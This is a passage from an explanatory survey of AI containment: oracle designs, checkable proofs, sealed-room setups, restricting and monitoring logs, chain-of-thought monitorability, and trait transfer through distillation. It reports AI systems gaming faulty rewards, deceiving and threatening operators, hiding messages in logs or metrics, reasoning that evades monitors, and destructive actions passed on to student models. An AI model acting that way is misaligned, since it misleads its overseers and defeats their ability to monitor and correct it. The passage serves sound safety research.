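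Another reply is to ask the system only about decisions the team can reverse. Choosing which of two experiments to run first usually qualifies, while releasing a new organism doesn't. But people can undo a decision only after they notice it was wrong, and a false answer may go unnoticed for years. They also can't easily undo the trust they have placed in the system, which affects the questions they ask next.

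Fixing all the questions in advance helps with this. If each of 20 yes/no questions depends on the answers before it, there are 2²⁰ − 1, or just over a million, questions the operators might ask, which is too many for anyone to review, whereas a fixed list has only 20. In the failing-tests example, a reviewer would have seen the question about removing the filter and could have struck it out before the system answered anything.

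None of these precautions defeats the objection entirely, because somebody still has to decide what to ask and what to do with the answer. They do make steering much harder, and they are most useful for technical questions with definite answers. They help little with questions about strategy or about the system itself, which are often the ones a laboratory most wants to ask.

### Proofs that a program can check

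A long answer is less worrying if a program can check it before any person reads it. Mathematical proofs are the clearest example. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, a person writes a theorem as a precise formal statement, and a person or an AI system supplies the proof. A small checking program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the ones before, so nobody has to trust its author.

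Narrow answers can be very valuable. If a contained system settled a conjecture that mathematicians had worked on for decades and wrote its proof in Lean, a mathematician who completely distrusted the system could still accept the theorem, because Lean can check the proof.

In principle, finding out whether a conjecture is true needs hardly any bandwidth. People could write formal statements of the conjecture and its negation and give both to the contained system. A checker on a separate, isolated machine would receive the system's proof and report only which statement it had confirmed, if either. With three possible reports, the channel carries at most 1.6 bits. The checker needs its own machine because a system that is good at hacking might interfere with a checker on the same computer.

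The checker confirms only the statement it receives, which may not be the one people meant. Suppose a company wants proof that its door-lock software never admits anyone who isn't on the staff list. If the formal definition of "admits" leaves out visitors' passes, the proof can be valid even though the software lets visitors in. People should therefore write the statement before the system sees the problem, and ask someone else to look for gaps. This is harder in advanced mathematics, where one line may depend on hundreds of definitions. Any definitions the system supplies need the same review.

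The proof's text may also convey more than the theorem. A proof file contains comments and names that its author chooses, and a theorem usually has a vast number of valid proofs. A file of 100,000 lines holds far more text than a long book, so it is not a narrow channel if people read it. A program can delete the comments and replace the names with numbers, which removes the parts most likely to influence a reader, but the author can still choose among valid proofs. It would be safer if nobody read the file, but mathematicians generally want to know why a theorem is true, and they may value a proof's ideas more than the result.

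Checking a proof protects only against deception. A proof can be correct, answer the right question and still be dangerous to release, for instance if it shows that a widely used encryption method is weak.

In *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs*, Carlson (2021) proposed interactive proofs as a more flexible form of checking. A weak verifier gives a much stronger prover unpredictable challenges, and a prover making a false claim is likely to fail some of them. If each round catches a false claim at least half the time, the chance of accepting it after 20 independent rounds is less than one in a million. The verifier can be a simple program, so the exchange doesn't expose a person to persuasion.

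The method works only for claims that someone can state mathematically. Carlson acknowledged that proving various properties of an AGI would require many other representations. Nobody has a formal definition of "this answer will not mislead its reader", so a verifier can't yet check that claim.

### An oracle rewarded only when nobody reads its answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, can give long answers. It removes the reward for manipulating people instead of the room to do it. Most of the time, the operators switch the oracle off with a reward of zero and only then read its answer. Occasionally, at random, they never see the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits to see what happens, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure. The reward is

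*R* = *I*_E × *S*(*F*, *o*)

where *I*_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise, *F* is the quantity the operators asked about, *o* is the oracle's answer, and *S* is a score that is highest on average when the answer equals the expected value of *F*. A simple choice is *S* = −(*F* − *o*)².

Suppose the operators ask how many servers will fail next month, and 12 will fail if nobody reads the forecast. One time in 20, the answer is erased before anyone reads it. In an erasure, answering 12 earns a score of 0 and answering 15 earns −9, or −0.45 on average over all questions. An answer crafted to make the operators open a network connection earns nothing extra, because the reward is already fixed at zero by the time anyone can read the answer.

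The oracle therefore predicts what would happen if nobody read its prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6, a forecast of 6 raised the profit to 7.8. During training, the network's error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on forecasts that people read.

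An oracle rewarded for accuracy on forecasts that people read would have settled on 10.5 for the same company, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. That forecast would be perfectly accurate, but only because the oracle's own forecast had produced the result. The counterfactual forecast of 6 turns out wrong, but it gives investors the information they presumably wanted.

Counterfactual oracles are especially useful for warnings. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out false because somebody acted on them. A counterfactual oracle can forecast 40 accidents without being penalized when the operators prevent 35 of them.

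These advantages come with drawbacks. After erasing an answer, the operators can't put the same question to a second oracle, because the first might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. They also have to find out the truth another way, so if they asked whether a medical treatment works, somebody must test it. And the oracle learns only from erasures, so if one answer in 20 is erased, it would need about 20,000 questions to receive 1,000 scores. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the world model that the system uses for planning. This avoids hiding real answers but makes the result depend on that model.

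A more basic weakness is that the argument covers only a system that cares about nothing but this reward. Nobody has shown that an untrusted system is like this, and training a modern language model with a particular reward doesn't guarantee that it will pursue that reward. A system that wanted to escape for some other reason could use the long answers to try. The low-bandwidth oracle is partly protected against this because it can only choose from a short list of answers, whatever its goals. A cautious team could combine the designs by limiting a counterfactual oracle to one number at a time, which would carry about 10 bits if given to three figures.

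### Sealing the operator in with the system

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, allow full conversation but cut the operator off from the outside world while it lasts. The operator sits in a sealed room with the offline computer that runs the system. The system prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the session ends before the door moves, and the system gets a reward of 0 for every remaining step. Each session also has a time limit.

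The system tries to maximise its reward for the current session only. It can't affect anything outside until the operator leaves, and by then the rewards for that session are final, so taking over the world would not increase its reward. Cohen and colleagues call such a system unambitious.

The system has to learn that its rewards work this way, but it might instead come to believe that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory eventually holds. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into doing something after leaving that would alter the memory. Both beliefs fit the evidence equally well as long as nobody has tampered with the memory.

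To favour the harmless belief, the design penalises explanations that need a lot of memory during a session. An explanation that uses ℓ cells of memory gets a starting weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is ½, ten extra cells reduce the weight about a thousandfold. Keeping track of the outside world as well as the room should take extra memory, so the system should come to prefer explanations in which outside events don't affect the current session's reward.

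Cohen and colleagues proved that the system eventually becomes unambitious, with a probability that approaches 1 as the penalty grows harsher. The proof depends on two main assumptions:

- The true explanation of how the world works is among those the system considers from the start. This requires such an enormous set of explanations that no real computer could run the system.
- Any sufficiently accurate explanation in which outside events affect the current reward needs more memory than the true one.

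They also assume that nobody tampers with the computer and that no information leaves the closed room.

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) presents evidence on the memory assumption from ten simulated control tasks. It compares the size of each task with the size of the smallest neural network that had performed above the median on it. The network's widest layer had 20 units for a task with two state variables, and 400 or 1,600 units for the two tasks with 24. This supports the general idea that larger environments take more memory to model, but the assumption is about a room and the world that contains it. Cohen and colleagues called the evidence preliminary and suggested comparing environments where one wholly contains the other.

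A team also needs to know what happens in the first week, and a result that holds only eventually doesn't cover that. Cohen and colleagues could offer only an informal argument about the early sessions. They expect the system to learn quickly that it gets no more reward once the door opens, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. A human mentor also chooses the system's actions in some sessions, often at first and then less and less, and could teach it this directly.

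Even an unambitious system may give bad answers, because it earns its reward by convincing the operator. Suppose the operator has chest pain and asks whether it needs emergency treatment. If the truthful answer is yes, the operator will leave and the system will lose the rest of its reward, so it has a reason to say no. For ordinary errors, Cohen and colleagues suggest that operators return with what they have learned and ask for the best argument against the next proposal. They also describe a version in which two systems argue opposite sides in the same room, and both lose if the door opens early.

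The system might also threaten to cause damage in the outside world unless the operator gives it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues consider this less dangerous than it sounds, because the system can act outside only through the operator. The operator can defeat the threat by leaving and doing nothing, but may be too frightened to see this.

The sealed room protects people because the system has no reason to influence events outside it. If the design's assumptions fail, the operator leaves after an unrestricted conversation with an untrusted system, remembering what it wrote. A laboratory that tried the design could still keep that operator out of decisions about the container for at least a month, the waiting period that the persuasion experiments suggest.

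## When logs and metrics should be restricted

*The AGI Containment Problem* recommends great care with logs and metrics once a system is intelligent enough, even though reading a log looks much safer than holding a conversation, because developers send nothing back. A log records the system's behaviour, and the system has some choice in how it behaves. If it can influence what the log records and expects a person to read it, it can use the log to send a message.

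Even a narrow record leaves some room for hidden messages. The 2016 paper gives the example of a system that hides messages in the images it produces. Babcock and colleagues added in 2017 that a system might adjust its computation to shape a graph of its power use. Anyone who looks at that graph receives output from the system, although nobody intended it as an output.

A log can also become part of a two-way exchange. If a team reads each night's log and writes the next day's tasks in response, the system may be able to work out from those tasks how people reacted to what it wrote. A team that wants one-way contact has to finalize the tasks before it reads the log.

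### How much the system shapes each record

Records differ in how much of their content the system chooses. The table starts with the records it shapes most directly.

| Record | Examples | How the system can shape it |
|---|---|---|
| Text it writes | Answers, reports, written reasoning | By choosing the words |
| Records of its actions | Commands it ran, files it opened | By acting differently |
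| By-product numbers | Error rate, running time, power use | By working better or worse, faster or slower |
| Measurements of its internal state | Readings that researchers take of activity inside the model | By changing how it computes, often without knowing what they measure |

The order follows Babcock's advice that information is safer when the system controls it less directly. But records of actions often include text the system wrote, such as file names, search queries and code comments, and those parts need the same care as a report.

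Babcock also thought output was safer if the system had optimised it for a known goal other than persuasion. A system trained only to win at chess chooses its moves to win games, so a list of those moves is unlikely to contain an appeal to the operator. Answers from a chatbot trained on human ratings are less safe by this standard, because the training rewarded whatever the raters liked.

The two pieces of advice conflict for written reasoning. A reasoning model writes every word of its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem, so this text belongs with the riskiest records. But *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that training often rewards only the final answer. That pushes the reasoning towards whatever helps the model get the answer right, with no direct reward for pleasing a reader.

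Current models also have little deliberate control over their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported tests of 13 models. Each task combined a problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding a certain word. The frontier models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often stated in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but continued anyway. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied only 5% of the time with instructions like reasoning about a genetics problem without the word "chromosome", and that models followed instructions about their final output more reliably.

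For now, a model's reasoning is probably safer to read than its answers. But the tests measured obedience to a user's instruction, and a model trying to hide a goal of its own might do better or worse. OpenAI found that larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, and that models had slightly more when they knew they were being monitored. Control fell when models reasoned for longer, and in one small model it fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning.

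### Hazards for the people who read logs

A message in a log can influence its reader even if the reader never replies. The short written messages in the 2025 persuasion experiments had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation. People may also be less guarded when reading a log, because it looks like a neutral account of events. If a test fails and the system writes in the log that a network filter caused the failure, a tired engineer looking for the fault may well remove the filter.

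In 2017, Babcock and colleagues were worried about ordinary software flaws, which researchers keep finding in the tools meant to isolate programs. They were less worried about log messages that take over the mind of anyone who reads them, an idea from some futurists that they mentioned as an extreme speculation.

Such flaws matter for logs because every record needs a program to display it. Even plain text can be unsafe, according to Babcock's slides for *The AGI Containment Problem*, because some display programs treat parts of it as instructions. A harmful file can exploit a flaw in the program that opens it and affect the reader's computer, which may have the network access that the container denies the system. A team can reduce this risk by opening records in the simplest adequate viewer, on a separate machine with no network connection. The 2016 paper also proposed strengthening debuggers,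 the tools programmers use to inspect a running program, because their makers rarely expect the program to be hostile.

A record can also become less informative when developers train the system on their judgments of that record. Suppose a monitor checks a model's reasoning for signs of cheating, and training penalises the model whenever the monitor finds any. The model may learn not to cheat, or it may learn to cheat without mentioning it, and the log will look better in either case. Korbak and colleagues warned that this pressure can also be indirect. For example, if people see the reasoning while they rate answers, it may affect their ratings, and training on those ratings will then reward models for reasoning that people like.

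Developers have accidentally applied this kind of pressure. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argued that such incidents give a misleading picture of a model's alignment, because bad behaviour may go unnoticed or look like an honest mistake. OpenAI also found that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several models it later released. Its analysis showed no clear loss of readability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

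A model's reasoning can become uninformative even if nobody grades it. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three models on tasks with faulty rewards. In one task, the instructions set a word limit but the reward went to answers that exceeded it. The models learned to write up to three times the limit, but their reasoning was still mostly about staying within it. Across three tasks, a monitoring model that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the cases where the models exploited the faulty reward.

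Yan and Hewitt also found a partial remedy. They had a language model infer from the training records what the reward actually favoured, and added that description to the trained model's instructions. The model then tended to mention the real reward in its reasoning, and their two measures of readability rose by an average of 24 and 42 percentage points. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reported gains from training models directly for readable reasoning, but left open whether the gains would survive further training or a model's attempts at evasion.

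### When another AI system reads the records

A laboratory can have a second AI model read the logs. This protects people from whatever the logs contain, and the model can read far more than any team could. But language models sometimes follow instructions hidden in the text they read, which is another reason to limit a monitoring model's powers. The monitor can also make mistakes, as the 18% figure shows.

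Training a model on another system's records is riskier than letting it read them, because training changes the model permanently. Developers often do this through distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher", usually because the student is cheaper to run. In July 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student could pick up a teacher's preferences from data unrelated to those preferences, an effect they called subliminal learning.

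Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the basic experiment with small open models. It runs as follows:

1. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love a certain animal, such as wolves.
2. They ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train a student on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The student starts as a copy of the same base model and never sees the instruction about wolves.
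4. They ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

In the most favourable of the settings that matched the original experiment, one model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before this training and 50.4% afterwards. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained the whole model instead of using LoRA, which trains only a small add-on. It also mostly disappeared when the general instructions at the top of the conversation differed between training and testing. When those instructions were left blank in the test, the model mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of its answers.

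Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly when teacher and student shared a base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and the student learns a similar shift when it imitates the numbers. Another model represents the same animal differently, so imitating the numbers doesn't teach it the same preference. When Blank and colleagues applied such shifts to OLMo, it became worse at predicting numbers written by a similarly shifted Qwen model, which is from a different family.

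Later experiments with more realistic records make it doubtful that a laboratory could safely train a model on an unrelated model's records, even though these results suggest it could. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, trained a teacher model to delete files and accounts even when less destructive options were available. They then recorded its plans for safe tasks, such as listing directories, and removed every record that mentioned deletion in any of 25 ways. A student model trained on the remaining records chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous tasks, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

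Some of that increase came from the training format, because a student trained in the same format from a harmless teacher reached 6.9%. The results also ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across three training runs. But the effect still appeared when the students' actions had consequences in a simulated environment, where 33.9% of the student's attempts irreversibly destroyed something, compared with 6.4% for the original model. When the teacher was a Llama model and the student a Qwen model, the destructive rate rose from 16.2% to 25.5% on average, although one of the three students ended well below the starting rate.

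Filtering did not solve the problem. Dang and colleagues had another AI model check the records that passed the initial filter for any hint of destruction. It removed one record in 1,200, and the students trained on the rest were no safer. The initial filter may even have contributed to the problem. It removed between 39% and 84% of the destructive teacher's records, so the mix of tasks that remained could have held information that no single record did.

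Correct answers to ordinary questions can pass on a model's disposition too. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of a teacher model, one more willing than the other to risk harming people to meet a business goal. Both answered the same science and reasoning questions, and student models were trained only on the correct answers. Students of the more cautious teacher avoided harm more often in unrelated scenarios. Granite, a student from a different model family, did so 51.5% of the time with the more cautious teacher and 28.1% with the other. Having another model rewrite the answers did not remove the difference, but Granite showed hardly any difference with a second pair of teachers.

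Numeric scores alone can sometimes pass a preference from one model to another. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a student model wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and a judge model with a favourite animal scored each list. The student trained on these scores and never saw anything the judge wrote. Its preferences moved measurably towards the judge's animal in 17 of 48 versions of the experiment. The shifts were small, typically too small to change which animal the student named, and Kim and Choi detected none when the judge came from a different model family.

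These experiments show that records can look harmless to people reading them and still be unsafe for training. They don't show that an untrusted system could deliberately pass its goals to another through its logs, since researchers had planted the traits in every case, and most of the models were small. A team should keep an untrusted system's records out of other models' training data unless it has a strong reason to include them, and be especially strict with the system's successors, which may share its base model. Redwood Research raised a related concern that a model trained on an earlier model's misleading reasoning could partly inherit the habit.

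If a team does use such records, it should inspect the data and also test the student's behaviour broadly. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students of a teacher with a favourite colour often moved towards similar colours, sometimes more than towards the teacher's favourite. A test for one bad habit could therefore miss a closely related one.

A monitor that reads records without training on them avoids most of this risk, but perhaps not all. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites earlier work which found that merely including the number "087" in a model's instructions could make it favour owls. Choosing a monitor from a different model family is an easy precaution.

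### How much a metric can carry

Suppose a dashboard shows a score rounded to one of 100 values and updates it every hour for 30 days. Each of the 720 readings carries up to 6.6 bits, so a system that completely controlled the score could send about 4,800 bits, as much information as a page and a half of ordinary prose. A daily pass or fail result over the same period would carry at most 30 bits.

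Complete control is a worst case. If the system could only choose between two neighbouring values each hour, the dashboard would carry 720 bits, and random variation in the score would reduce this further. People glancing at a chart are also very unlikely to decode it into letters, but another program could do so easily. A team that wants to keep two AI systems apart should therefore not let either read the other's dashboard.

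People are more likely to be misled by a false test result than by a message hidden in it, because a system may have a motive to falsify its tests. If 30 passes in a row would get a system out of its container, it could get out by falsifying nothing more than a daily pass or fail. Making a metric coarser limits hidden messages but doesn't prevent false results. To detect those, the team has to repeat the test under different conditions or compare the result with a measurement that the system can influence less.

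### The case against restricting logs

Developers use logs to find out that something has gone wrong, so restricting logs can hide faults from the people in charge. Suppose a system's error rate is normally 2% but jumps to 40% for three hours one night. If developers see only a daily pass or fail result with a limit of 10%, the system passes, because its average for the day is 6.75%. Hourly figures would have shown the fault immediately.

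Delaying access to records is also dangerous, because a fast switch for stopping a model is of little use to someone who doesn't know when to press it. If a rule had withheld every record for a day when an OpenAI research model reached the internet in September 2026, people wouldn't have known about it until the next day.

The 2016 paper stresses accurate records. It requires that the system have no direct control over its log files or debugging information. A programmer who inspects the system's state should see the computation that took place, not a version chosen by the system. To study a fault, developers also need to rerun a test with added instruments and get the same result, which they can't do unless they keep the inputs.

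Korbak and colleagues made the fullest case for reading a model's reasoning, in a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and several other organisations. They pointed out that misbehaviour is often visible in a model's reasoning, in phrases such as "Let's hack". Reasoning can also reveal a bad goal before the model acts on it, or show that the model has recognised a test. OpenAI said in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* that monitoring reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs.

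They also gave a reason to expect that reading a model's reasoning will be most useful when the stakes are highest. A model of the usual design can do only a limited amount of thinking before it writes each token, so it has to use the text as working memory for a long chain of steps. A plan to copy itself to another computer unnoticed would probably take many steps, so some of the planning should appear in the text. By this argument, developers who follow the 2016 rule would be most careful about reading the logs when the logs are most informative.

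Korbak and colleagues acknowledged that a model's written reasoning may omit the incriminating part of a plan, and that some harmful actions need little reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* lists several reasons why written reasoning may also become less informative, including rewards for brevity and larger models' weaker reliance on it. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that improved the model's performance also made it reveal less of its thinking. If written reasoning is already becoming less informative, developers have good reason to read it while it is still useful.

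Records also allow outsiders to hold developers to account. Winter (2026) argued in *Suspicious Minds* that AI should not become more capable in ways that make it harder to scrutinise. A company allowed to restrict its logs for safety reasons could also use that permission to hide an embarrassing test.

The case against restriction is stronger than the case for it, at least for current systems. The benefits of reading logs are documented, while the danger to human readers is an inference from persuasion experiments that did not involve logs. But the case against restriction mostly shows that developers must keep complete records and have somebody examine them promptly, which doesn't require all forty people in a laboratory to read an untrusted system's reports in full. Protecting a log from tampering also doesn't make it safe to read, because any manipulative messages in it remain.

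### Keeping every record but limiting its readers

A team can keep every record and restrict only who reads it in raw form, how soon, in how much detail, and whether anyone publishes it. The container should immediately copy each record to storage that the system can't reach and where no one can change or delete it. If a restriction turns out to be a mistake, the team can then go back and read what it missed.

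For the laboratory with forty staff, the limits on readers might look like this:

| Record | Who reads it raw | What other staff see |
|---|---|---|
| Answers and reasoning | An automatic monitor at once, then two trained readers working separately | A fixed form that the readers fill in |
| Actions | The monitor at once, then the readers and security staff | The type of action, the time and whether the container blocked it |
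| By-product numbers | The monitor and the engineers who run the job | A daily pass or fail, or a rounded figure |
| Internal measurements | The researchers who take them | The researchers' conclusions |

The monitor gets everything immediately because delaying its data would do the most harm. In the example of the bad night, it would receive the hourly error rates and raise an alarm while other staff still received one result a day. After an alarm, a trained reader should also be able to open any relevant record straight away.

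The 2017 guidelines noted that an intrusion detection system might need to censor the details of what happened. For example, an alert could report that a job tried to open a network connection at 02:14 and that the container stopped it, without repeating what the AI system tried to send. The on-call engineer can act on that information, and a trained reader can examine the withheld text.

A delay is most useful for gatekeepers because they may feel pressed to respond to raw reports as they arrive, especially if the system calls a problem urgent. They can wait for the readers' form, which should include the evidence for and against a change. If the form leaves them unsure, they can ask the readers to check a particular point or order another test.

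Limiting detail leaves less room for hidden messages. If the hourly dashboard showed one value a day, rounded to ten levels, its capacity over a month would fall from about 4,800 bits to 100. Babcock and colleagues also suggested adding noise to outputs to remove hidden messages, and controlling how people view the outputs. Because noise could also hide a fault, it would be a poor choice for the only copy of a record, but a team can add it to the version that most people see.

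Korbak and colleagues thought that showing users a model's raw reasoning could help them notice and report faults. Unlike private reading, however, publication could also put developers under pressure to train the reasoning to look safe, for legal reasons or to protect their reputation, and they would then learn less from reading it. Korbak and colleagues made no recommendation. A laboratory could publish counts and conclusions while letting outside evaluators read the raw records. This would also make it harder to misuse the restrictions to hide bad results.

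No AI developer appears to have restricted its logs out of concern for how they might affect the people who read them. Monitoring has instead expanded as models have improved. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would expand its monitoring of reasoning. By November, its monitoring covered most uses of its models, including every internal use that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

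Companies withhold reasoning from customers for commercial and security reasons. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes how OpenAI tries to stop outsiders from using its models' raw reasoning to train their own models. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI was partly concerned about the spread of skills such as hacking, because models trained on exact reasoning did better than models trained on summaries.

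O'Shei objected that customers who run AI agents need to read the reasoning to notice when an agent is going wrong, and that hiding it lets a bad process run longer. The overseers of a contained system would face the same problem if a rule kept the raw text from all of them.

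## Setting the levels and moving between them

A team that has decided who may talk to its model, in what form, and who reads the logs still has to combine these decisions in one policy, and revise it as the model changes. The procedure has six steps:

1. Estimate each of the system's abilities from the latest tests.
2. Add a margin for error and for growth before the next test.
3. Judge how strong the evidence is that the system's goals are safe.
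4. Choose which people may use which channels.
5. Record the reasons, and what evidence would overturn them.
6. Set the date of the next review. If nobody carries it out, the permissions lapse.

Choosing who the system may communicate with, and through which channels, is the hardest part because the team has to turn a capability score into a list of permissions. Researchers have proposed several scales of restriction that could help, but the scales measure different things.

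### Existing scales of containment

Babcock and colleagues describe Yampolskiy's 2012 levels of communication as classifying communication by how much information is shared. A team could build a similar scale in bits, with 20 bits for 20 yes/no answers, about 3,000 for a page of prose, and about 12,600 for seven 300-word chat replies.

A scale based on bits works well at the strict end, because 20 bits can't hold an argument, but less well at the permissive end. A ten-page report holds 30,000 bits, more than twice as many as the chat, yet the chat is probably more dangerous because the system sees the operator's replies.

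*The AGI Containment Problem* grades containment by what it costs the developers. The examples below come from that paper and the 2017 guidelines.

| Level | Cost to developers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Light | About that of developing and using a software library | Firewalls, virtual machines, an off switch within easy reach, a filter that keeps sensitive data from the system |
| Medium | Noticeable loss of performance or convenience | Stopping the system from accumulating information about its researchers, extra live supervision, specialised hardware, a virtual environment with few clues about the outside world |
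| Heavy | Severe loss of performance, convenience or usefulness | A few shuffled yes/no answers, running the system as an encrypted computation, a data centre in a very inaccessible place |

The levels are cumulative, so light containment uses some of the layers of medium containment, which in turn uses some of the layers of heavy containment. In 2016, Babcock and colleagues thought that light containment was enough for the AI research of the time, but would probably not be enough for a system that had shown it could improve itself. In 2017, they defined heavy containment by confidence as well as cost, requiring developers to have strong theoretical reasons to believe that it would hold even a superintelligence.

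The guidelines grade measures by how much they burden the team, which is an odd basis for a safety policy. The grade is a better guide to whether a team will agree to a measure than to how well the measure protects. A reliable measure that slows nothing down but doesn't work with the team's usual programming tools counts as medium. Once somebody made it compatible, it would presumably count as light, though it would protect exactly as well as before. Keeping gatekeepers away from the chat window is almost no burden, and it may do more against persuasion than moving the data centre to a remote island.

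Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, took his model from nuclear power plants, which rely on several defences that act at different points in an accident. (A treacherous turn is the moment when an AI system starts to act against the people in charge of it.) He proposed four levels of defence:

- **Design.** The system has safe goals, or at least fails harmlessly, as a reactor's physical design can prevent a nuclear explosion.
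- **Limits and monitoring.** Developers restrict the system's abilities and stop it at the first sign of a treacherous turn, as control rods drop into a reactor when the chain reaction speeds up.
- **Isolation.** Barriers separate the system from the outside world, like the concrete building around a reactor.
- **Outside measures.** People try to stop a system that has already got out, which Turchin regards as a last hope.

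A communication policy belongs mainly to the two middle levels. Turchin puts protection against social manipulation under limits and monitoring.

If each of four layers fails one time in ten and the failures are independent, all four fail together only one time in 10,000. Turchin acknowledges Yudkowsky's objection to this kind of multiplication. A sufficiently capable system might get through or around every layer. If there is a 1% chance that the system is this capable, the overall chance of failure is at least 1%, a hundred times the multiplied figure. A policy that requires approval from two gatekeepers and an outside evaluator has the same weakness if all three rely on one misleading report.

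Turchin also proposed limiting how often people use a powerful system. If each use has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disastrous error, a team has about a 90% chance of avoiding one over 1,000 uses and a 99% chance over 100. He suggested saving these uses for problems that need them. For example, a team could ask an oracle once for the code of a narrower program, then use that program to search for drugs. The number of permitted uses should fall as the system becomes more intelligent. He guessed that an oracle with an IQ of 100 could run a billion times without being able to take over the world, while one with an IQ of 1,000 would be unsafe to run even once, though he conceded that IQ doesn't really extend that far.

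None of these scales can replace the capability estimate, because bits, costs and layers describe only how strict a restriction is. The team needs the estimate to decide when to use a stricter one. Turchin's limit on uses comes closest to linking strictness to estimated capability, but he gives no way to determine the risk per use.

### Weighing a channel's value against its risk

A simple decision rule is to open a channel if its value exceeds the expected harm. If *V* is the value of using the channel, *p* the chance that it leads to serious harm, and *H* the size of that harm, the team opens it when

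*V* > *pH*

If several channels pass, the team chooses the one with the greatest *V* − *pH*. All the figures have to cover the same amount of use, such as one session.

Suppose serious harm would cost 10,000 units. A session with free text is worth 10 units and a session with narrow answers is worth 4. With two invented sets of risks, the net values are:

| Risk per session | Free text | Narrow answers |
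|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 for free text, 0.00001 for narrow answers | 10 − 1 = 9 | 4 − 0.1 = 3.9 |
| 0.001 for free text, 0.00005 for narrow answers | 10 − 10 = 0 | 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 |

The team should allow free text in the lower-risk case and narrow answers in the higher-risk one. Free text is worth 6 units more than narrow answers, so it is the better choice as long as it adds less than 0.0006 to the risk.

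The rule works poorly when the team is unsure of the risk. Suppose its best guess for free text is 0.0001, but the true figure could be 100 times lower or 100 times higher. The net value of a session is 9 at the best guess, 9.99 at the lower figure and −90 at the higher one. If all three figures are equally likely, the average risk is about 0.0034 and the average net value is about −24, so a team that used only its best guess would open a channel it should have kept closed.

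Suppose instead that the team is nearly sure of its best guess and sees only a small chance that the risk is 100 times higher. If the risk of narrow answers really is 0.00001, they become the better choice once that chance is slightly above 5%. The decision then depends mostly on how likely the worst case is, which the team probably knows least about.

More testing can't easily settle the matter. To be 95% confident that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 per session, the team would need about 30,000 sessions without serious harm. Three operators each holding two sessions a day would take nearly 14 years. Even that record would be weak evidence if the system could behave well until it had a better opportunity to cause harm.

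With a fixed threshold, the team decides in advance that nobody may chat with a system above a certain score, so it doesn't have to argue about probabilities when a new system is ready. This also guards against bias, since a researcher who badly wants to use the new model can easily find a reason to lower the risk estimate tenfold. An auditor can check whether the team kept to a threshold much more easily than whether it estimated a tiny probability honestly.

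A threshold can also be wrong, and it ignores the value of a session, so it would block one that might end an epidemic as firmly as one that would save an afternoon's work. A sensible compromise is to set the threshold by applying the decision rule with pessimistic figures, and to let only the people who approve policy changes grant exceptions.

Companies have proposed both fixed and adjustable limits. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes statements that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI published on November 30. Dario Amodei said that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use it for research to improve future models. The delay applies regardless of test results and gives researchers time to study the model first. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed people, which could change as confidence in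 safety methods grows. The 14-day delay is easy to check but may be too short. An adjustable limit could fit the evidence better, provided that somebody other than the developer judges how much confidence the safety methods deserve.

### A worked policy for a fictional model

The policy below is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Forty people work on a model named Larch, which nobody yet has good reason to trust. They grade its persuasive ability from 0 to 100, and use the top of the estimated range to choose one of four levels:

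- **Level 1 (below 30):** less persuasive than an ordinary person.
- **Level 2 (30 to 49):** about as persuasive as an ordinary person.
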